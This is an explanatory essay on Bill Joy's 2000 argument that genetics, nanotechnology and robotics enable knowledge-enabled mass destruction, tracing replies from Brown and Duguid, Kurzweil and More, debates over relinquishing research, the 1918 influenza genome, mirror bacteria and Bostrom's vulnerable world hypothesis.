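# Bill Joy on knowledge-enabled mass destruction: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

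## What Joy argued in 2000 about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) is mass destruction that requires knowledge but not large facilities or rare materials. The American computer scientist Bill Joy introduced the term in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR, would put such destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. His remedy was to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

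Joy had spent his career building computers and software. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote the programs that grew into Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system that he later adapted for the Internet. He cofounded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was still its chief scientist when the essay appeared.

### Origins of the essay

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that humans would become robots or merge with them, and Searle was replying that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled him most. It describes a society that hands more and more decisions to machines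 because they decide better, until people depend on them so much that turning them off would amount to suicide. In the passage's other scenario, humans keep control, but a tiny elite holds it and no longer needs anyone else's work.

Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions murderous and criminally insane, but felt he had to answer the reasoning. He found support for it in *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which died out within a few thousand years of meeting competitors from the north. He thought that in a fully free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

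Two of the essay's three warnings, those about nanotechnology and robotics, depend on news Joy heard in the summer of 1999. Physicists had persuaded him years earlier that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, would not work any time soon. That summer, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that these circuits would let computing power keep growing for another 30 years, which made intelligent robots plausible by 2030, and that profits from the circuits would draw investment into the rest of nanotechnology.

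### The steps of the argument

Joy's case for KMD starts from a contrast with the nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons of the 20th century. He scattered the steps across a long and personal essay. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. NBC weapons demanded things that few people could get. A nuclear bomb took rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to take large programs.
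2. GNR technologies will demand neither. Whoever has the knowledge will be able to use them.
3. Knowledge, unlike uranium, needs no mining or refining. Anyone can copy it, and nobody can call it back.
4. The products of GNR can copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a large disaster.
5. Companies are developing GNR for profit, whereas governments developed NBC weapons in their own laboratories. Commercial pressure will push the technologies forward and spread them.
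6. The power of mass destruction will therefore pass from states to what Joy called "extreme individuals".

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is a forecast. Joy gave Walker his reasons for it in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, which the *Wild Duck Review* printed the same year. He said that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were all becoming computational fields, and that as work moves from the bench to the computer, the barrier to entry falls and eventually disappears. He granted that biologists still needed laboratory experiments. The hardest question about KMD is whether a written recipe could ever be enough to make a biological weapon, and Joy's essay barely addresses it.

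Step 4 adds self-replication, which would let a small effort cause enough harm to justify the word "mass" in Joy's term. Without it, easily obtained knowledge would make many people capable of only modest harm.

### One bomb and one replicator

A bomb goes off once, but a replicator that doubles leaves 2ⁿ copies after *n* doublings, which is 1,024 after ten, about a million after twenty, and about 1.07 billion after thirty. The person who released the first copy does no further work to produce the rest. Joy gave Walker a more everyday comparison between a flu that spreads from one sneeze to the next and bombs, each of which has to be made in a factory and set off by someone.

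Exponential growth never lasts long in practice, and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out why in the month Joy's essay appeared. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers the most extreme case, in which microscopic machines consume living things to make copies of themselves. Freitas wrote their growth as M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the time one machine needs to reproduce. The smallest plausible machine would have about 70 million atoms and weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. All the carbon in living things would make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. If τ is 100 seconds, growing from one machine to that total mass takes 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

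That is about 109 doublings. The fastest bacteria reproduce every 15 to 20 minutes, and at 20 minutes each, 109 doublings would take about a day and a half. Bacteria have been able to copy themselves this fast for billions of years without consuming the planet, so something other than copying speed must limit their growth.

Freitas found several limits on how fast self-replicating machines could spread. They could run short of raw materials, since carbon makes up about 23 percent of living matter but only 0.03 percent of crustal rock, and a shortage of sulfur alone could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Machines drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the globe, but a million release sites would cut that to 40 minutes, so distance hampers an accident far more than a planned attack. Heat is also a limit. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only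 about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish, and faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect early. His reassurance assumes that somebody is watching and has defenses ready. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle added that real replicators would wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies.

These limits protect the biosphere as a whole better than they protect people. A limit that takes effect at the hundredth doubling would not prevent a catastrophe at the thirtieth, and an infection that began with one person would reach a billion people after thirty doublings. Epidemics usually stop because too few people can still catch the disease, or because people keep apart and vaccinate.

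### Plague, gray goo and robots

Genetics was Joy's plainest case. His worries about the field included genetically modified crops and the possibility of engineering humanity into unequal species, but his main concern was what he called a White Plague. The name comes from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, builds a contagious disease that kills selectively. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Organisms already replicate, so step 4 needs no breakthrough here. Joy relied on the novel instead of explaining how a lone biologist would actually make such a disease.

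Joy's argument about nanotechnology drew on the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler expected them to bring abundance, but he also warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, which specialists nicknamed "gray goo". Joy thought this could start with a simple laboratory accident. He also thought someone could build such devices to strike only a certain region, or only people with certain genes, so an attacker would not have to be suicidal.

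Robots pose a different sort of threat. Joy wrote that once an intelligent robot exists, it is "only a small step to a robot ..." that makes improved copies of itself. Humans might then lose to that species, as the marsupials in Moravec's example had lost. Joy was also repelled by the happier prospect of people downloading their minds into machines in search of near immortality. He suspected they would no longer be human in any sense we understand.

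The plague, gray goo and robots in Joy's essay can all replicate themselves. The harm could come from malice, accident or displacement by machines, but Joy mostly does not distinguish between these three dangers.

The concept of knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) fits deliberate attacks better than accidents. An attacker with a recipe and modest equipment fits every step of the argument. The spread of knowledge also makes accidents more likely, because it gives more people access to dangerous technology. But a well-equipped corporation can have an accident too, and the point that large facilities are unnecessary doesn't help explain that case. The weaker fit matters because Joy seems to have feared accidents most. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a "normal business venture" with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw.

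The displacement of people by machines has little to do with knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD). In Moravec's scenario, robots outbid people for resources, and in Kaczynski's, machines become too useful to switch off. Both scenarios require enormous industries and the willing cooperation of nearly everyone. Since neither depends on a lone individual with dangerous knowledge, catching every such individual would not make either scenario less likely.

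### The reply from Brown and Duguid

John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's PARC research center in Palo Alto, had recently written a book with Paul Duguid on the social side of information technology. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that Joy had raised a serious problem but accused him of tunnel vision for following each technology along its own track and leaving out the society around it. They recalled a physicist who in 1940 promised household uranium power and atomic cars, and experts who as late as 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The actual number was about 100. Genetic engineering had recently met the same kind of resistance from protesters, regulators and wary shoppers, who stopped a seemingly unstoppable industry within a few years. One company that had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified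 corn faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up where it should not have been.

Brown and Duguid's main argument was that every replicator depends on an environment, which people can change. Their example of replication out of control was an invasive seaweed then spreading off France and California. It needed a niche without predators, and the native seaweeds it smothered could not organize against it. Humans can organize, and have held diseases back with sanitary codes, the reporting and tracking of cases, and habits as simple as washing hands. Brown and Duguid argued that artificial replicators would be weaker than seaweed because, according to Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had worked with Drexler, such replicators function only in carefully controlled surroundings.

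Brown and Duguid cited the English economist Thomas Malthus as a cautionary example. He held that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically. If population doubled every 25 years, after two centuries there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. In fact the world's population grew about sixfold. Farming became far more productive, and people who moved to industrial cities wanted smaller families. Malthus's arithmetic was correct, but he did not account for these changes. Brown and Duguid added that his mistake did harm by providing a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the 19th century. They feared that overestimating genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might similarly lead to people losing civil liberties.

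This argument answers Joy better for some of his technologies than for others. It is very strong against gray goo, because a nanomachine would need a supply of the right chemicals, which the open world does not provide. Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix later made much the same case, University of Toronto Magazine reported in 2004, arguing that natural chemicals are too varied for a runaway replicator to cope with. The argument is weaker against a human virus, because the environment it depends on is the human body, and there are billions of those. Brown and Duguid replied that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its host and so its own future. That is true over the long run, but a disease that spreads before it kills can do a great deal of damage in the meantime.

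The other difficulty is speed. The population Malthus thought was doomed took 25 years to double, and the adjustments that saved it took generations, but the number of people with an infection may double in days. Joy had told Walker that technology was changing about a thousand times faster than culture. The number is plainly a guess, but the worry behind it is the right one to raise with anyone who trusts institutions to adapt.

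Brown and Duguid set out to show that GNR would not annihilate society, though they conceded that people might do "savage things to one another" with it. Their argument is a natural reply to Joy's title, but his concept of KMD also covers lesser disasters, such as a plague that killed fifty million people and left civilization standing.

### The forecasts and the record

Joy wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". No assembler exists in 2026. In a newsletter piece, *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, the policy writer James Pethokoukis found that Joy's nanomachines were still a science fiction cliché. Real nanotechnology, he wrote, had become a branch of materials science, with products such as waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants.

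Laboratory work shows how far off the forecast was. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies described building with carbon a few atoms at a time. They worked at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero, with a scanning tunneling microscope, which maps a surface by measuring the tiny current between the surface and a probe. Specially designed molecules served as both probe and tool. The researchers brought a silicon chip up to one molecule, let a pair of carbon atoms bond to a prepared spot on the chip, pulled the chip back, and used a fresh molecule for the next pair.

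The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. Three further steps, which together produced two four-carbon chains side by side, succeeded 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four without a fault is about 70 percent, for a structure of eight carbon atoms. The minimal replicator that Freitas, a coauthor of the new work, described in 2000 has 70 million atoms.

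Joy was wrong about the date but may yet prove right about the possibility. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, had argued that molecules could not be assembled mechanically because a tool's "fingers" would be too fat for the job and too sticky to release their load. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a review on a cryonics website, concludes that the experiments support Drexler against Smalley on this point but fall well short of an assembler. Cryonicists are not neutral judges, since they hope nanotechnology will one day repair frozen bodies, but the carbon did leave the tool and stay where the researchers put it.

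In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and wished he had given it a less catchy name. He wrote that runaway replicators are physically possible but that nobody has a reason to build one. Designers had moved on to desktop factories, which would make products more efficiently than any swarm of replicators. He saw the chief danger in what people would choose to do with such power amid economic and strategic competition. His argument answers Joy's fear in 2000 of a laboratory accident but not his fear of deliberate misuse, which is the part of Joy's case that KMD fits best. It also weakens step 4, although a cheap factory that mass-produced weapons would provide some of the multiplication Joy expected from replicators.

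Pethokoukis suggested that Joy's essay "may have played a role" in holding back assemblers, which have still not been built. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American research program that began in 2000, attracted early excitement as a route to Drexler's machines but never pursued them, possibly because of fears like Joy's. Pethokoukis offered no document linking a funding decision to the essay. Drexler gives the idea some support, saying that researchers who wanted to distance their fields from gray goo denied that molecular manufacturing was possible, and that these denials hindered research. But the chemistry has also turned out to be very hard, which alone might explain most of the delay. If Pethokoukis is even partly right, the episode supports Brown and Duguid's prediction that warnings like Joy's would tend not to come true, because a society that hears them changes course.

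Brown and Duguid's judgments about machines that use language have held up less well. They wrote that computer science was "almost as far as it ever was" from matching the learning, language or common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 where experts, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, settled on zero. They wrote that artificial life would stay a metaphor until machines managed among themselves to enter a debate, take a class, survive a committee meeting, design a lab or pass a law. Language models now debate one another, learn from instruction and draft legislation on request. They have not organized unions or constitutional conventions, but few people would still cite an inability to converse as the reason machines won't displace humans.

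Joy's forecast about robots extends to 2030, and its conclusion has held up better than its reasoning. He expected molecular electronics to mature within the decade and supply the computing power for intelligent machines. Instead, machines learned language from enormous quantities of text, using silicon chips that manufacturers still pattern with light. Joy considered it a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but no robot can yet gather its own materials and build a working copy of itself.

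## Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He considered two other ways for humanity to survive, escaping into space and building defenses, but rejected both and called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative".

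### Escape, shields and what Joy left out

Some people Joy took seriously wanted humanity to colonize the galaxy with probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. He wrote that this might be necessary by the middle of the century if Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the pace of robotics. He asked who would be responsible for the nearly everyone left behind, and suspected that the travelers would take their problems with them.

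Joy's example of a failed shield was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet nuclear missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had heard discussions of the project, thought that local defenses might let through only a few percent of missiles but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He dismissed shields against genetics and robotics in a few lines, without an example. He told Walker that defense against engineered viruses, including ones nobody has seen yet, would have to be perfect, just as nuclear defense does.

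Joy was right that an imperfect defense fails against warheads, since a shield that misses 3 percent of them still loses cities. But an imperfect defense can stop an epidemic, which shrinks whenever each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise cause R more, blocking a little over 1 − 1/R of transmissions is enough, or just over two thirds when R is 3. Self-replication, the feature Joy feared most, makes this possible because each blocked transmission also prevents all the infections that would have followed from it. His worry still holds in a weaker form, because defenses take time to set up, a new disease can kill a great many people first, and a determined attacker could release another.

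Joy's argument by elimination also needed a complete list of options, but his list left several out. Governments could restrict who uses a technology without stopping research on it. Engineers could design machines that fail outside controlled conditions. Societies could also put more of their inventive effort into protection. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, describes economic models of this last option, in which richer societies tend to shift from growth toward safety because extra consumption matters less to them than a better chance of staying alive. Joy also judged relinquishment less strictly than its alternatives. He admitted that it would need policing on an unprecedented scale and would meet strong resistance, difficulties he might have treated as fatal to a defensive shield.

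### The precedent of biological weapons

Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, followed in 1972. According to Joy, the Americans had realized that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue nations or terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so the United States would be safer if it did not invent them.

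He wanted to apply the same approach to companies. Inspectors would check their facilities and cyberspace, and new forms of intellectual property protection would make firms more willing to open their files. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the doctors' Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. A London group called the Institute for Social Invention had already drafted such an oath for scientists, engineers and executives, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*. Joy acknowledged that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action under his scheme.

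The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992. Joy didn't mention any of this, although it was public knowledge when he wrote. He called for a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons", but the Convention had no inspectors. Governments were still negotiating an inspection system in 2000, and the talks collapsed the following year after the United States rejected the draft.

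Joy himself said GNR would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because nuclear work had divided reasonably well into civil and military uses, and bomb tests and radioactivity made it easier to detect. GNR work has no such clear division, and the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that anyone has stopped. Biopreparat exploited this difficulty, and the Soviet program stayed officially secret for about 20 years despite its huge size. Verification would be harder still under Joy's concept of KMD, because if knowledge alone is enough, inspectors have no large facility to look for.

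The precedent is also weak because the United States hardly needed biological weapons when it had nuclear ones, and because research on dangerous germs continued in the search for vaccines and treatments. The decision may well have been wise, and most countries seem to have kept to the treaty. But they gave up a use of knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, which is closer to what Kurzweil wanted than to what Joy wanted.

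### Kurzweil on how much to give up

Kurzweil (2000) replied in October with *Promise and Peril*. He accepted the danger, pointed out that he had helped bring it to Joy's attention, and said he often ended up defending Joy against skeptics. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He disagreed with Joy about what he called granularity, meaning how finely to divide technology before deciding which parts to abandon. Kaczynski wanted to abandon all technology, and Kurzweil understood Joy to want whole fields abandoned. Kurzweil favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up particular dangerous designs while the field around them continues.

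He argued that the benefits and risks of a field come from the same work. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their bioengineered treatments were canceled. He said nobody could shut down nanotechnology as a single field, because it was the natural result of miniaturization in countless unrelated projects. To support his argument, he quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good, naming him only after the quotation, as he had done in his book. The mathematician John von Neumann had reached a similar view in 1955, predicting in a passage Clancy quotes that any division of technology into useful and harmful subjects would dissolve within a decade.

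This argument is also a problem for Kurzweil's own proposal, because if good and bad are inseparable, it's hard to see how anyone could give up only the bad designs. The best answer is probably that good and bad are harder to separate in knowledge than in products. A chemist can understand how a replicator would work and still obey a rule against building one that survives outdoors. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed such a rule for nanotechnologists. Ralph Merkle had suggested a "broadcast architecture" for nanomachines, which nobody can build yet. The machines would carry no instructions for copying themselves and would have to receive them from a secure central server, so one that escaped could not multiply. This was Kurzweil's favorite safeguard, but he conceded that it is impossible in biology, including for viruses, because every organism carries its own genetic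 code.

Kurzweil also warned that broad bans would push research underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Even with a monopoly, terrorists might not get far. The Soviet case shows that a government can hide a large program, but terrorists would find it much harder. They would also lack the journals, suppliers and trained recruits that an open field provides. Even open work on nanotechnology has not produced an assembler in 26 years.

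Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses can keep up. He estimated that the damage they do is much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, and he expected a far more vigorous response to anything that could kill. But programmers can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, and owners can restore lost files from a backup. Vaccine makers took about 11 months to get the first authorized Covid-19 doses to the public, and that was a record. Joy thought even the computer case owed something to luck. In an interview with Reiss (2003), *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, he said nobody had yet spread a virus that erased people's disk drives, though it was easy to imagine someone doing so.

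In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil and Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science both rejected Joy's prescription. Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose what to give up, because people are so bad at judging where technologies are headed. The history of nanotechnology supports his view, since a ban in 2000 would mostly have stopped better coatings and fabrics. Kurzweil replied that people can see the danger in college laboratories that can make pathogens without foreseeing every use of the technology. That seems right, and it suggests that relinquishment is easier to justify when the danger is close and specific.

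Joy may not have wanted to close whole fields. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, if its developers took proper care, and he wrote of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies". Kurzweil reported that he and Joy agreed in conversation that technology should progress. Kurzweil's best arguments may therefore be aimed at a proposal Joy didn't make, but Joy invited the misreading by never listing what he would give up.

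### More's two charges

The philosopher Max More wanted people to use technology to overcome aging and other human limits. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that relinquishment was both unworkable and "ethically appalling". He thought six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that offered cures, wealth and military strength. Countries had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. More saw some use for fine-grained relinquishment but thought that only careful developers would observe it. They would be disarming unilaterally while reckless developers carried on. He wanted open societies to move faster and build defenses first.

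Max More's nuclear example is weaker evidence against relinquishment than he suggested. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them, so rules that some governments break can still be worth having. Joy's view of shields also counts against More's plan. If attack is easier than defense, a race to build defenses will spread the means of attack as well. This problem is most serious in biology, but More did not address it there because he set genetic engineering aside as "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI.

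More objected on ethical grounds that Joy had biased the argument in favor of relinquishment. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. Relinquishment would require a great sacrifice, More wrote, because billions of people suffer from diseases and hunger that these technologies might relieve. He also argued that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress. Few readers will agree with that, since progress depends on people surviving. But he was right that the harm of stopping the research should be weighed against the risks of continuing it, though neither he nor Joy tried to estimate that harm.

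### What a pause in science would cost

Clancy made such an estimate for biology by comparing the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. With the pause, a "time of perils" when small groups can engineer new pandemics starts a year later, but future generations are also poorer and less healthy.

In a simplified version, a parent decides on behalf of a child and a grandchild. Let *d* be the extra chance of dying each year from an engineered disease, and let *U* be the value of a lifetime. One more year of danger threatens the child and, through the child, the grandchild, so the expected loss is 2*dU*. A year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by a fraction *x* through higher income and *y* through better health, a gain of about (*x* + *y*)*U*. The loss equals the gain when *d* = (*x* + *y*)/2. Clancy put *x* at 0.125 percent and *y* at 0.261 percent,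 so the break-even danger is a little under 0.2 percent a year. His full models give 0.13 to 0.15 percent.

In a world of eight billion people, 0.15 percent is about 12 million deaths a year. Clancy took his forecasts of the actual danger from a tournament in which subject experts debated superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts' answers imply 0.0385 percent, or some three million deaths a year, and the superforecasters' imply 0.0021 percent, or about 170,000. By either forecast, the pause does more harm than good if only deaths short of extinction matter.

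Including the risk of extinction can reverse the result. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023 percent, more than 140 times the superforecasters' 0.00016 percent. The pause is worthwhile if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare on the experts' figures, or 20,000 to 100,000 years on the superforecasters'. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 percent. The tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, so both sets of figures rest on little data.

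If scientists have already published the dangerous discoveries, a pause comes too late and only does harm. Faster science might also bring defenses sooner and shorten the dangerous period, as More hoped.

Joy never proposed stopping all science, and a narrower ban could be justified at a lower level of danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one line of research supplies 1 percent of the benefits of science and half of the danger. Giving it up would then be worthwhile once the overall danger passed roughly one fiftieth of the original threshold, or 0.003 percent a year. That is less than a tenth of the experts' forecast and only slightly above the superforecasters' figure. Kurzweil's question about granularity can therefore matter as much as the size of the danger.

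### The 1918 influenza genome

Joy and Kurzweil agreed in October 2005 that the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus should not have been made public. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people from 1918 onward, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had put its genome in a public database. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005), a *New York Times* opinion piece, called this extremely foolish. Kurzweil and Joy regarded the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb because it required no plutonium or enriched uranium. They wanted scientists to publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain the virus's virulence, and to share the full sequence only under security assurances. Foresight Institute quoted their call for international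 agreements to limit such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses.

The scientists had good reasons to publish. Bird flu was spreading in Asia, and the 1918 virus seemed to have jumped from birds to people. Researchers who knew which changes had made it so deadly could watch for them in new strains and test drugs and vaccines against them. Open publication also let laboratories everywhere check the work, including those that might not have been on a list of approved recipients. A US government advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the research beforehand and supported publication.

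In the 21 years since, there is no public record of anyone using the genome as a weapon. That somewhat supports the scientists, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because such attacks would be rare even if publication had made them more likely. Kurzweil and Joy knew that nobody could withdraw the genome once it was published. They were also asking for less than Joy had in 2000, since the research was finished and they objected only to making all of the results public.

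Joy had meanwhile moved toward Kurzweil on defense. In a February 2006 talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he still held that attack has the advantage, but said that "sensible defense" was necessary because no limit on access would stop a crazy person. He said concern over the opinion piece had led his venture capital firm to raise $200 million for work on pandemics and biodefense, including antivirals, vaccines and rapid tests. Later that year he told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that he did not expect humanity to become extinct this century. He also proposed making companies insure themselves against the catastrophes they might cause, so that the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. Insurance suits the business accident that Joy feared most, but not terrorism, because terrorists would not buy it.

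### Self-policing and mirror bacteria

Joy told Reiss in 2003 that he stood by everything in his essay, but he did not want governments to enforce limits on research. He said that centralized schemes such as Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal data for signs of terrorism, don't work. He thought scientists had to police themselves, with an oath and international bodies promoting ethical conduct. This is hard to reconcile with the vast verification regime he called for in 2000. Asked what would make scientists accept such limits, he answered, "Catastrophe." He had written a book of remedies but was holding it back because the remedies did not satisfy him.

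An oath would not have stopped Kaczynski, but self-policing can still keep dangerous knowledge from existing if everyone able to produce it agrees to stop in time. Scientists have recently tried this with mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms, and it might escape immune systems and predators because they recognize molecules partly by their shape.

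On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria and backed the call with a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of the signatories had been working toward mirror life and gave it up. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that they believed nobody was still actively pursuing mirror bacteria.

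The call is fine-grained relinquishment, since it rules out the organism but not mirror molecules, which might make good medicines. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms, ECOticias reported. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization followed in February 2026 with guidance that supports research on the molecules but treats self-replicating organisms as off limits.

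Scientists still disagree about how close research should be allowed to come to creating a mirror organism. Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some want to ban or heavily restrict the field. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended voluntary commitments and an international code of conduct, which could be a step toward government regulation of the key enabling technologies. Ireland (2026) found in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention was proving difficult despite wide agreement on the danger.

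The scientists had advantages that Joy could not count on for GNR as a whole. Few laboratories could attempt the work, and no company depends on selling mirror bacteria. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) said that mirror life did not exist and might become possible in 10 to 30 years, so no one has yet had the ability to break the agreement.

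## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as a more general form of the argument

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments became far better at preventing disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Biologists noticed the danger of mirror bacteria years before anyone could make them, but Bostrom was concerned with inventions whose dangers might not be noticed in advance.

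Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thought humanity had so far avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The world can escape this only by moving far enough away from what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is the present state of the world, which Bostrom defined by three features:

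- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

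Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Today 15 percent is about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. A plague that killed fifty million people would count as mass destruction for Joy but fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

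Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Since the hypothesis includes no date, it cannot fail the way Joy's 20-year forecast for assemblers did. For the same reason, civilization's survival until now is little evidence for or against it.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which powers both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

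Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. The US government might have banned nuclear physics outside secure facilities, but it would then have had to close university departments without explanation, and the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. Eventually one of them would have talked, or a scientist abroad would have made the same discovery.

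Governments could also have tried to remove the ingredients, but existing glass would have remained for years after a ban on its production, and civilization can't do without metal. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

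If nuclear weapons did not require rare materials, even they would be a case of KMD. The example also shows that mass destruction does not require self-replication, on which Joy's argument relied heavily. One person with an easily made bomb could destroy one city, but hundreds of such people could devastate a civilization without ever meeting.

Self-replication matters more when the weapon is harder to make. Bostrom imagined a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, one successful team could cause a global catastrophe, and he thought civilization would probably fall within a few years.

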